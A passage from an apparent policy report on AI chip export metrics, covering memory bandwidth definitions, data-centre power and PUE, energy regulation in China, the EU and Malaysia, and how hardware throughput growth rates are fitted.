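Measurements of large-scale use are less favourable to the H20. For inputs of 4,096 tokens, Zhang and colleagues got 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second from each server of eight H20s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 50,302 and 17,373 for eight H100s running a closely related model, about three times as many of each. The comparison is rough, since the H100 team spread the model over more chips and partly simulated a technique that speeds up output. But a threefold gap is too large to be consistent with a general claim that the H20 is 20% faster, though it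 is less than half the gap in TPP.

The H20 now also comes in two versions. The 141 GB version has the same peak throughput as the 96 GB one, and so the same TPP, but faster memory. LMSYS compared it with Nvidia's B300, which has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and 45.6 times the peak throughput, counting 4-bit operations on the B300 and 8-bit operations on the H20. For a single user, the B300 generated 383.7 tokens per second and a server of eight H20s generated 271, so the B300 was only 1.42 times as fast. LMSYS had tuned its software heavily for the H20, which narrowed the gap.

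### How BIS defines the memory figures

BIS defines the memory figures in the notes to its January 2026 rule on sales to China, printed in the Federal Register (2026).

"Total DRAM bandwidth" is the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, at which data can move between a chip and its dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chip's working memory. It includes memory inside the chip's package, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and memory outside it, such as the GDDR chips on a graphics card's circuit board. A chip that reads HBM at 6,000 GB/s and GDDR at 1,000 GB/s has a total DRAM bandwidth of 7,000 GB/s. If the measure counted only memory inside the package, a designer could lower the total by moving some of the memory outside.

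"Interconnect bandwidth" is the combined rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, including the standard connection to the rest of the computer but excluding links to other chips in the same package. Nvidia's figure of 900 GB/s for the H100's NVLink already counts both directions, so doubling it would overcount. Adding 128 GB/s for the PCIe connection gives an interconnect bandwidth of about 1,030 GB/s, compared with a total DRAM bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s.

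Some chips can also use memory attached to another processor. The GPUs in Nvidia's GB200, for example, can use the memory of the general-purpose processor beside them. Under BIS's notes, an exporter must include the bandwidth of such memory in total DRAM bandwidth unless the interconnect figure already includes it. This applies wherever the memory is and however the chip reaches it.

A designer could still shift bandwidth from the DRAM figure to the interconnect figure. The January rule limits TPP and total DRAM bandwidth, but only requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth. If a designer routed memory through a general-purpose link to get under the DRAM limit, BIS would see an unusually high interconnect figure, but that figure wouldn't disqualify the chip from case-by-case review.

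Exporters must also report "copackaged DRAM capacity", which the notes don't define. The name suggests it covers only memory inside the package, so adding a lot of GDDR outside the package would raise a chip's DRAM bandwidth without raising its reported capacity. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP on rented computing power doesn't take memory into account, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 despite its faster memory.

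### What the memory figures miss

Software can store weights in 4 bits instead of 8, which halves the space they take up and the bytes the chip reads per token. SGLang's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running that model, lists 16 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for an 8-bit version and eight for a 4-bit one. The H20 can't do fast 4-bit arithmetic, but LMSYS still stored most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights in 4 bits and did the arithmetic in 8 bits. Together with more compact cache storage, this gave a pair of H20 servers room for ten times as much text.

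LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each GB200 GPU generated 9,087 tokens per second with mostly 8-bit weights and 13,386 with 4-bit weights and lower-precision arithmetic in other parts of the model. Designers also shrink the key-value cache. Llama 2 7B needs a 2.1 GB cache for 4,096 tokens, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs about a quarter of that because groups of its attention heads share keys and values.

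Another technique, speculative decoding, lets a chip produce more than one token per read of the weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues got between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens from each pass, depending on how many they guessed. This helped when batches were small and the H20's arithmetic units were partly idle. At 32 requests per chip, guessing more tokens cut output by 18%, because the chip used scarce arithmetic capacity on wrong guesses. Software improvements of this kind can add up quickly. PyTorch reports that output on Nvidia's GB300 rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU between April and June 2026, at the same speed for each user and with no change to the chip's specifications.

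Operators can also spread a model over many chips, so limiting the memory of each chip doesn't limit the size of the model a buyer can run. Spreading the model does increase traffic between chips. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 32 H20s instead of 16, each chip had fewer weights to read and was about 5% faster with eight requests at once. With 32 requests, each chip was 13% slower, because about three quarters of the traffic between experts had to leave the server over slower links, compared with half when using 16 chips. How well a buyer can make up for small memories by adding chips therefore depends on interconnect bandwidth within and between servers.

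## Measuring power and energy, and the rules built on them

Buyers who add chips to make up for small memories also need more power, and running each chip takes more than the rated power on its data sheet. An H100 draws up to 700 W, but the other processors and fans in its server also draw power, as does the building's cooling. Planners estimate a site's needs by converting the chip's rated power into server power, then into IT power (the power of all the computing equipment), and finally into the power of the whole site.

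### From the chip to the whole site

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates power per chip from the server's rated power. Nvidia's DGX H100 server is rated at 10,200 W, or 1,275 W for each of its eight chips. The 575 W above the chip's own rating goes to general-purpose processors, memory, networking parts and fans. Epoch then multiplies by 1.14 to cover computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and storage, which gives 1,453 W of IT power per chip. Epoch's uncertainty range for the multiplier is 1.00 to 1.35.

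IT power leaves out cooling and electrical losses. To include them, one multiplies by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment

At a PUE of 1.2, a site uses another 0.2 W on cooling and losses for every watt that goes to the computers. Epoch's range for PUE is 1.1 to 1.7.

| Power per chip | H100 or H200 | GB200, per GPU |
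|---|---|---|
| Server power | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| IT power (server power × 1.14) | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| Site power at a PUE of 1.1 | 1,598 W | 2,299 W |
| Site power at a PUE of 1.2 | 1,744 W | 2,508 W |
| Site power at a PUE of 1.7 | 2,470 W | 3,553 W |

At a PUE of 1.2, an H100 needs about two and a half times its rated 700 W. The GB200 figures come from a rack of 72 GPUs that draws up to 132 kW, so each GPU's share includes some of the power used by the rack's general-purpose processors.

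Companies often announce a data centre's size in megawatts without specifying whether they mean IT power or site power. At rated power, 100 MW of IT power is enough for about 69,000 H100s, while 100 MW of site power at a PUE of 1.2 is enough for about 57,000.

PUE can also mislead because the line between computing equipment and cooling is partly arbitrary. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* that Nvidia's H100 server contains 12 fan modules, and that a meter at the plug counts their electricity as computing. Suppose a site uses 100 MW for servers and 20 MW for everything else, a PUE of 1.2. If the operator switches to liquid cooling and removes 8 MW of server fans, the site's total falls from 120 MW to 112 MW, but its PUE rises to about 1.22. PUE also leaves out how much computing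 the site does, so a hall full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE.

### The electricity used by a 90-day run

Ten thousand H100s have an IT power of 14.5 MW, so over 90 days (2,160 hours) they would use 31.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At a PUE of 1.2, the whole site would use 37.7 GWh. Counting only the chips, at their rated 700 W each, gives 15.1 GWh, or 40% of that total. The same run would use 34.5 GWh at a PUE of 1.1 and 53.4 GWh at 1.7.

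Ten thousand GB200 GPUs would use 54.2 GWh over the same 90 days at a PUE of 1.2, 44% more than the H100s. But each GB200 GPU has about 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit throughput. If both kinds of chip achieved the same share of their peak, the GB200s would finish the H100s' work in about 36 days and use about 21 GWh.

All of these totals assume that the equipment draws its rated power the whole time, and it rarely does.

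### What H100 servers draw in practice

Newkirk's team used power measurements that Brookhaven National Laboratory took on one eight-chip H100 server. The laboratory recorded the server's draw every five minutes while it trained a language model (Llama 13B) for eight hours and an image classifier in two configurations. It also measured the server idle and under a stress test that ran all the processors at full load. Cluster behavior can't be studied on a single server, so the team added public data from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company that had trained models on up to 64 H100 servers and recorded their power about every two seconds. The combined dataset has 116,646 readings from nine training jobs.

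| H100 server | Average draw | Share of rated 10.2 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.8 kW | 18% |
| Image classifier, small batches | 4.6 kW | 45% |
| Image classifier, large batches | 5.8 kW | 56% |
| GPT-3 175B, on 64 servers | 7.7 kW | 75% |
| Llama 13B, on one server | 7.8 kW | 76% |
| Stress test | 8.4 kW | 82% |

No job averaged more than 76% of the rated power, and the highest single reading was 8.76 kW, or 86%. Chips working on a large model often pause to wait for results from other chips or data from memory, and their power drops each time. But power falls proportionally less than the work does. In the small-batch image job the GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, probably because they kept waiting for memory, yet the server drew about 60% as much power as it did when training Llama.

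The team then fitted a curve in which a server's power starts at the idle level and rises towards a ceiling as the job gets more computationally intense. They compared three ways to estimate a job's energy use. Multiplying the job's hours by the server's rated power missed the measured energy by 37% on average. Using only the rated power of the eight chips missed it by 27%. The fitted curve missed by 11%, and by 5% on four jobs left out of the fitting.

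For a 90-day training run on 20,000 H100s, the curve predicts 7.3 kW per server and 49 GWh in total, compared with 68 GWh at rated power. Both totals include a PUE of 1.1 and a further 10% for power conversion losses. PUE normally covers these losses already, so the totals may be somewhat high, but their ratio would be the same. Using 7.3 kW per server in the 10,000-chip example above lowers its total from 37.7 GWh to about 27 GWh.

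The main weakness of this evidence is that the largest job in the dataset used 512 chips, while commercial developers train on tens of thousands. Newkirk and colleagues infer that the power draw of an 80,000-chip cluster could swing by about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds, but readings taken every two seconds cannot capture changes that fast.

Rated power remains useful for designing a building, because the wiring has to handle the highest load, but it is less useful to a utility trying to predict demand. An employee of a Virginia utility said that the problem with a facility claimed to be 100 MW is knowing "how much demand is that really".

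### What MLPerf adds

The cloud company's readings came from MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks in which companies time how long their systems take to train a given model to a given quality. Some also submit power measurements. Because every system has to reach the same end point, the results give the energy needed for a whole job, which a wattage alone can't. In the 2024 round, Sustainable Metal Cloud adapted Llama 70B to a new task on three sizes of system:

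| H100 servers | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 3.4 kWh |
| 8 | about 5 minutes | 5.4 kWh |
| 64 | about 2 minutes | 12.1 kWh |

The 64 servers finished about 17 times faster than the single server but used 3.6 times as much energy. Starting up and waiting for other servers take up a large part of such a short job, so the energy penalty would probably be smaller in a run lasting months. Still, calculating the energy requires knowing how many chips shared the work, as well as the model and the number of operations.

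MLPerf jobs are much smaller than commercial ones. The company's GPT-3 test used 465 kWh. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) cites an estimate of almost 1,300 megawatt-hours for the original training of GPT-3, about 2,800 times as much.

### Operations per second per watt

Energy efficiency is peak throughput divided by power. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that does a trillion operations per second per watt does a trillion operations per joule of energy. The table shows each chip's dense peak rate divided by its IT power.

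| Trillions of operations per second per watt | H100 | GB200, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| FP8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| FP4 | not supported | 4.8 |

Halving the bit length doubles both efficiency and peak throughput. Shorter numbers also take less energy to move. Reading a bit from memory often takes about ten times as much energy as computing with it on the chip, according to Makin and Maliakkal.

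The GB200 is about 1.8 times as efficient as the H100 when both use the same format, and 3.5 times as efficient if one compares its FP4 figure with the H100's FP8 figure. Where one measures power matters as much as the format. Dividing the H100's FP8 rate by the chip's own 700 W gives 2.8 trillion operations per joule, twice the figure in the table.

Supercomputer rankings show much lower efficiency, largely because they use 64-bit arithmetic. JUPITER, a German machine, achieves 63 billion operations per second per watt, according to Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki (2026), in *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*. That is less than a twentieth of the H100's FP8 figure, but the H100's own 64-bit peak is only 96 billion per watt of chip power.

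Efficiency can also be used to estimate a training run's energy use from its total computation. At the H100's FP16 efficiency, 10^25 FLOP needs at least 4.1 GWh of IT energy. If the run achieves 20% to 70% of peak throughput and the equipment draws its rated power the whole time, the energy needed is 6 to 20 GWh.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix and Nvidia's GB200 rack

A country with enough electricity can build powerful systems even if its chips are inefficient. In 2025 Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into one machine. It competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs.

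| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak FP16 throughput | about 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power | about 560 kW (analysts' usual estimate) | 132 kW |
| Trillions of FP16 operations per second per watt | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Huawei's system has about 1.7 times the peak throughput of Nvidia's but draws more than four times the power. Matching its 300 petaflops with Nvidia's racks would take about 220 kW, 340 kW less than Huawei's system draws. Over a year, that difference comes to 3 GWh, or about $300,000 at an illustrative 10 cents per kWh, excluding cooling. Huawei's system has 384 AI chips and costs millions of dollars, so a buyer who can't get Nvidia's chips has little reason to reject it over the extra electricity cost.

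The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese local governments were cutting power costs by up to half for data centres with domestic chips, according to Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* (2025). 莊, summarising the same report for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, lists Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the places offering the discounts and adds that data centres using foreign chips do not qualify.

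Cheap electricity doesn't solve Huawei's other problems. The CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia rack, and Huawei can't make enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the chips are also harder to use together, because the network inside the CloudMatrix has less than half the bandwidth of NVLink and mainstream AI software supports it less well.

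### China's efficiency requirements

China regulates the energy use of both buildings and equipment, and it measures buildings by PUE. According to Uptime Institute's *China* (2025), new large data centres were to have a PUE below 1.3 by 2025, those in the country's designated computing hubs 1.25 or lower, and existing ones below 1.5 by the end of that year. In key regions operators must meet the target to get a licence, and most probably can. In the institute's 2025 survey, 84% of Chinese data centres less than ten years old were below 1.5 and 35% were below 1.3, though few Chinese operators responded.

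China's national efficiency standard for servers exempts high-performance systems, which would probably include most AI servers. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported on documents in which the planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, advised companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements in new and expanded data centres. Nvidia's H20 did not meet them, according to Harici's summary of that report, *Beijing’s energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*.

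If the commission measures efficiency as peak operations per watt, that would explain why the H20 failed. The chip is rated at 400 W and peaks at 296 trillion FP8 operations per second. That is 0.74 trillion operations per second per watt, about a quarter of the H100's figure, because the H20's rated power is more than half the H100's but its arithmetic is far slower.

The same newspaper later reported that Chinese chips were 30% to 50% less efficient than the H20. The comparison probably concerns real work such as generating text, where the H20's fast memory makes up for its slow arithmetic. It can't be based on peak FP16 rates, at least for Huawei's best chip, because the whole CloudMatrix system does 0.5 trillion FP16 operations per second per watt, while the H20 chip alone does 0.37 trillion. Whether the H20 is more efficient than its Chinese rivals can therefore depend on whether one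 counts peak operations or words generated.

The rule seems to have had little immediate effect. According to Quartz, officials were not strictly enforcing it, Chinese technology companies had increased their H20 orders, and Nvidia had reportedly adjusted the chip to comply. Nvidia defended its products' energy efficiency.

Beijing then took a more direct approach. In August 2025 it urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported. Later guidance barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money and required projects less than 30% complete to remove any already installed, according to Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. The government also subsidises electricity for less efficient domestic chips,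 so efficiency is evidently not its only reason for choosing chips.

### Energy reporting in the EU

The EU began by requiring disclosure. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use every year, along with figures such as PUE. At Epoch's rated power figures, 500 kW is enough for about 344 H100s, or a little over three racks of GB200s, so even a small AI data centre would have to report.

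Regulators can then turn reported figures into limits. According to the Uptime Institute, a proposed 2025 update to the directive would require data centres that open from 2027 to have a design PUE of 1.3 and achieve 1.4 in operation within three years, and older ones to reach 1.5 by 2030. Germany's national law goes further, requiring a PUE of 1.5 from all facilities by 2027 and 1.3 by 2030, and 1.2 from newer ones within two years of opening.

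Neither set of limits distinguishes an efficient chip from an inefficient one. If two sites each have a PUE of 1.2 and do the same AI work, one with H100s and the other with GB200s, both pass, although the H100 site uses about 1.8 times as much electricity. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki consider PUE insufficient on its own because dense AI clusters need a lot of chilled water. Operators in dry regions now give priority to the water a site evaporates per kWh.

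### Malaysia's plan to check chips against electricity

Malaysia wants to use power figures partly to police the chip trade. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use, how many GPUs they import, their locations, and the operators and large cloud companies behind them. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Data centres will have to declare only GPUs under US export controls, and the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026).

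In theory, an inspector could compare a site's electricity use with the number of chips it has declared. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it virtually impossible to count chips this way, because electricity use also depends on the chip model, the workload, the rest of the server and the site's PUE. Measured figures for H100 servers support this. For a site that declares 10,000 H100s, Epoch's multiplier and a PUE of 1.2 give a total power of about 3 MW with every server idle and about 12.5 MW with every server training a language model. An operator who shipped 3,000 of the chips abroad and ran the other 7,000 constantly would use about as much electricity in a month as one who kept all 10,000 and ran them 60% of the time.

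The check could still catch obvious cases. If the site with 10,000 declared chips drew only 1 MW, most of them would have to be switched off or somewhere else, and an inspector would have a good reason to visit. Only an inventory would show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware notes that the minister didn't say whether operators would have to supply serial numbers or accept inspections.

The disclosures may also be hard to collect. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and he wants a secure reporting system that protects commercial information. Operators that only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

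Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for power they reserve but don't use. An operator that books 100 MW and draws 50 MW would pay for all 100. The country's 117 data centre projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), which is more than the 22,500 MW the government expects the entire country to need in 2027. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* reports government projections that data centres will account for 11% of demand in 2027 and 21% of a much larger total in 2050. That works out at about 2,500 MW and 10,500 MW, so even in 2050 they would draw less than half of the current projects' combined maximum. A charge on unused capacity gives operators a reason to book closer to what they will need.

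### Projections of electricity demand

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that forecasts energy supply and demand, estimates how much electricity data centres use in each region. The Uptime Institute reports these IEA figures, in terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh):

| | Use in 2024 | Share of electricity, 2024 | Projected share, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 175 TWh | 4% | 6% |
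| EU | 70 TWh | 2.5% | 4% (Europe) |
| China | 100 TWh | about 1% | about 1.7% |

In 2025, the agency projected that electricity use by data centres worldwide would rise from about 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030. These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that store files and run websites. The 90-day run on 10,000 H100s would use about 0.02% of the electricity that American data centres used in 2024.

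Data centres use a low share of China's electricity, which helps to explain why the country can use inefficient chips, but the size of that share is uncertain. *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024), a report on low-carbon computing by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, estimates that data centres used 150 TWh in 2023, or 1.6% of the country's electricity. That is 50% more energy than the IEA estimates for 2024, and nearly the share the IEA expects for 2027. CAICT calculated its figure from 8.1 million standard server racks in use, so it and the IEA may be counting different facilities.

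Using rated instead of measured power also distorts projections of AI's electricity use. A forecaster who multiplies chip sales by the server's rated 10.2 kW, when servers average 7.3 kW, will overstate the electricity used for training by about 40%. Newkirk's team warns that overestimates can lead utilities to build power stations and lines whose costs they never recover, and that underestimates can leave AI developers short of power. The team expects the current overestimate to be temporary, since demand for AI computing seems likely to absorb any efficiency savings.

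## Building a time series and fitting a growth rate

Forecasts of electricity demand depend partly on how fast chips improve, and published estimates of the growth in a single chip's throughput range from 23% to 138% a year. Throughput doubles in a little over three years at the lower rate and in less than ten months at the higher one. The estimates use much the same manufacturers' specifications but cover different chips and number formats.

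### Choosing the chips, dates and format

Which chips to include in the time series depends on the question. A list of every GPU on the market includes laptop and gaming cards that nobody uses to train large models. A list of only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs covers what most AI companies buy but misses competitors that are sometimes faster. In 2025 AMD's best chip, the MI355X, had 12% more FP16 throughput than Nvidia's best, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

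An analyst can then fit a growth rate to all the chips or only to the best one at each date. Del Sozzo's team fitted both a full set of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and a subset of 18 top performers. FP16 throughput grew 62% a year in the full set and 69% in the subset. The choice matters much more for power, which grew 4.6% a year in the full set and 8.6% in the subset. A standard plug-in card can't draw much more than 300 W, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 W. Release date explains only 16% of the variation in power across the full set, compared with 91% for FP16 throughput, so 4.6% is a poor guide to the chips in AI data centres.

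An analyst can date a chip by when it was announced or by when buyers received it. Nvidia announced its B200 in March 2024, but most buyers of that generation got their chips in 2025. Either date is defensible if the analyst uses the same kind of date for every chip.

The number format should stay fixed, or the series will mix gains from faster hardware with gains from shorter numbers. This is difficult over long periods because hardware support for formats changes. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the FP32 rate for older chips, which handled 16-bit work at that speed. In FP64, the format for high-precision scientific work, Nvidia's throughput peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

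### Fitting the line

If throughput grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. With logarithms to base 2, each step of one on the vertical axis is a doubling, and the line is:

log₂(throughput) = a + b × year

The slope b is the number of doublings per year. The usual method, least squares, finds it from the averages of the years and of the logarithms:

b = sum of (year − average year) × (log − average log) ÷ sum of (year − average year)²

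Doubling time = 1 ÷ b

Annual growth = 2^b − 1

With natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope, and the answer is the same.

The table applies the method to five Nvidia generations, using dense FP16 rates in trillions of operations per second. The P100 and B200 rates come from Del Sozzo's data and the other three from Nvidia's data sheets.

| Chip | Year | FP16 rate | Log₂ of rate | Year − average | Log − average | Product |
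|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 19 | 4.25 | −3.8 | −3.87 | 14.70 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 6.97 | −2.8 | −1.15 | 3.22 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 8.29 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 9.95 | 2.2 | 1.83 | 4.03 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 11.14 | 4.2 | 3.02 | 12.68 |

The products add up to 34.67 and the squares of the fifth column to 44.8, so the slope is 34.67 ÷ 44.8 = 0.774 doublings per year. Throughput therefore doubled every 1.29 years, or grew 71% a year. Del Sozzo's team found a similar doubling time, 1.32 years, for its 18 top performers. Using 2,500 for the B200, as Dean's forecast does, would shorten the doubling time only to 1.27 years.

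Five points can't fix a growth rate precisely. A 90% confidence interval for this doubling time runs from about 0.9 to 2.0 years. Small changes to the data also move the estimate:

| Change to the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 1.29 years |
| Date the B200 to 2025 | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Leave out the P100 | 53% | 1.64 years |
| Use only the first and last chips | 82% | 1.16 years |
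| Use 8-bit rates for the A100 and H100 and 4-bit for the B200 | 102% | 0.99 years |
| Add Rubin (2026), in FP16 | 64% | 1.41 years |
| Add Rubin and measure TPP | 72% | 1.27 years |

The P100 has so much influence because it was the last generation without Tensor Cores. The V100 arrived a year later with 6.6 times the FP16 throughput, a jump that Nvidia has not repeated. A series includes this jump if it starts in 2016 but not if it starts in 2017.

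For the first five chips, TPP grows at almost exactly the same rate as FP16 throughput, but the two have since diverged. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, has the same FP16 rate as the B200, but its 4-bit rate is 14,000 trillion operations per second, compared with about 9,000 for the B200. An FP16 series would be flat that year, while TPP rose from 36,000 to 56,000. Rubin widened the gap, so analysts who want to project export scores should now fit TPP itself.

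### What the main data sets leave out

Epoch AI maintains the broadest collection for this purpose. *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) describes the file, which anyone can download and which Epoch AI updates daily. The file includes a chip if someone used it to train a notable AI model, a major cloud company rents it out for AI work, or its maker clearly designed it for AI. This covers Google's chips and older gaming cards that researchers used, but not general-purpose processors. Many cells are empty because Epoch AI relies on what manufacturers publish.

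Del Sozzo's data set is narrower and more uniform. It leaves out other companies' chips and Nvidia's superchips, such as the GB200. Because Nvidia documents its newest chips less thoroughly, the team had to work out the figures for the B200 and B300 from the specifications of whole servers.

A third collection comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) plots peak performance against peak power for more than 100 products. These range from chips that detect spoken commands using less than a watt to data-centre systems that draw several kilowatts. Many are small chips for cameras, drones and cars, and Epoch AI's rule would leave out most of these because nobody uses them to train notable models.

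Reuther and colleagues' survey is useful for comparing products at one moment, but it can't be used to estimate a growth rate. Its published table has no release dates, and its chart mixes 8-bit and 16-bit rates as well as single chips, cards and whole servers. Reuther and colleagues also drop some products that their makers have replaced or stopped selling. For example, they no longer include Intel's Max 1550, which Del Sozzo's team uses as the main Intel chip in its comparison of manufacturers. A trend fitted to the remaining products would probably understate growth, since weak old chips are more likely to have been dropped. The survey doesn't chart memory either.

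None of the three collections weights chips by sales, so a chip that sold a few thousand units affects a trend as much as one that sold millions.

### Why published throughput rates disagree

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) was for some time the standard reference, but it is now out of date because its data ended before Blackwell. It covered 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, 45 of which had an FP32 rate, and found that FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years. The 90% range, 2.1 to 2.6 years, comes from bootstrapping, which repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data. Rahman (2024), *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found almost the same rate for FP16, 36% a year.

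The 2023 study counted ordinary cores and Tensor Cores separately. It had FP16 Tensor Core rates for only eight chips, so it gave no growth rate for FP16 on Tensor Cores. Instead it compared each chip's rates in different formats. Moving from FP32 on ordinary cores to FP16 on Tensor Cores raised throughput about eightfold on average, which the study's summary rounds up to tenfold. The average gain was 13-fold for 8-bit integers and 18-fold for 4-bit integers. These averages leave out chips that were no faster in shorter formats. Throughput that doubles every 2.3 years takes about seven years to grow eightfold.

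Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of core belong in one series because a designer can give up some of one to make room on the chip for more of the other. They also object that Epoch AI's broader sample gives rarely used chips the same weight as the dominant ones. Their FP16 growth rate of 62% a year is 26 percentage points higher than Rahman's.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate much closer to theirs. It estimates that "raw machine learning performance per chip" has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, doubling every year and a half. That period includes the Tensor Core jump.

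The lowest and highest growth estimates come from more unusual choices. Del Sozzo's team reports that Martin Baily and fellow economists estimated growth of 23% a year by mixing laptop, desktop and data-centre GPUs and counting only FP32 on ordinary cores. At the high end is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's 2024 version compares the P100's 19 trillion FP16 operations per second with the B200's 20,000 trillion FP4 operations on sparse data, a gain of about 1,000 times in eight years. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130 times.

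| Estimate | Chips | Format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | All classes of GPU | FP32, ordinary cores | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 45 accelerators | FP32, ordinary cores | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Epoch AI's data set | FP16 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips since 2015 | Not specified | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs | FP16, with Tensor Cores | 62% | 1.4 years |
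| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 18 top Nvidia GPUs | FP16, with Tensor Cores | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Huang's law | 5 Nvidia GPUs | Shortest available, sparse | 138% | 0.8 years |

Growth rates that include Tensor Cores better describe how export scores have risen, because BIS takes a chip's highest score in any format. They are less reliable for forecasting. Epoch AI thinks designers have little or no room to shrink number formats further, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, since shorter formats and packages with several dies may soon stop yielding gains. Rubin is evidence that growth could continue, since its TPP rose sharply without a shorter format.

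### Energy efficiency and price

The published rates for efficiency differ in the same way. The 2023 study divided FP32 throughput by rated power for 43 chips and found a doubling every 3 years (range 2.7 to 3.3). Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported a doubling every 2 years, but it covers only leading chips and uses FP16 throughput on Tensor Cores.

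The growth rate depends on the number format. Over the six years from the P100 to the H100, FP16 throughput per watt of rated power rose about 19-fold, doubling every 1.4 years, while FP32 throughput per watt on ordinary cores rose only about 2.5-fold, doubling every 4.5 years.

Which chips count as "leading" also depends on the analyst's criteria. In October 2024, the most efficient chip in Epoch AI's data was Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 trillion FP16 operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. A list of the fastest training chips would leave out the MTIA because Meta designed it for running models.

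The November 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which corresponds to growth of only 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in 2.1 years. Dividing the five FP16 rates in the worked example by each chip's rated power (250, 300, 400, 700 and 1,000 W) gives growth of 44% a year, or a doubling every 1.9 years. Leaving out the P100 gives 28% and 2.8 years. The calculated rate can be close to either figure, depending on whether the series includes the arrival of Tensor Cores. The slower rate is safer for a forecast that starts from today's chips. Epoch AI also says the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is roughly 32% growth a year.

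All these rates use thermal design power, the amount of heat the manufacturer tells customers to plan for. Manufacturers calculate it differently, and the Epoch AI study warns against using it for exact comparisons between companies.

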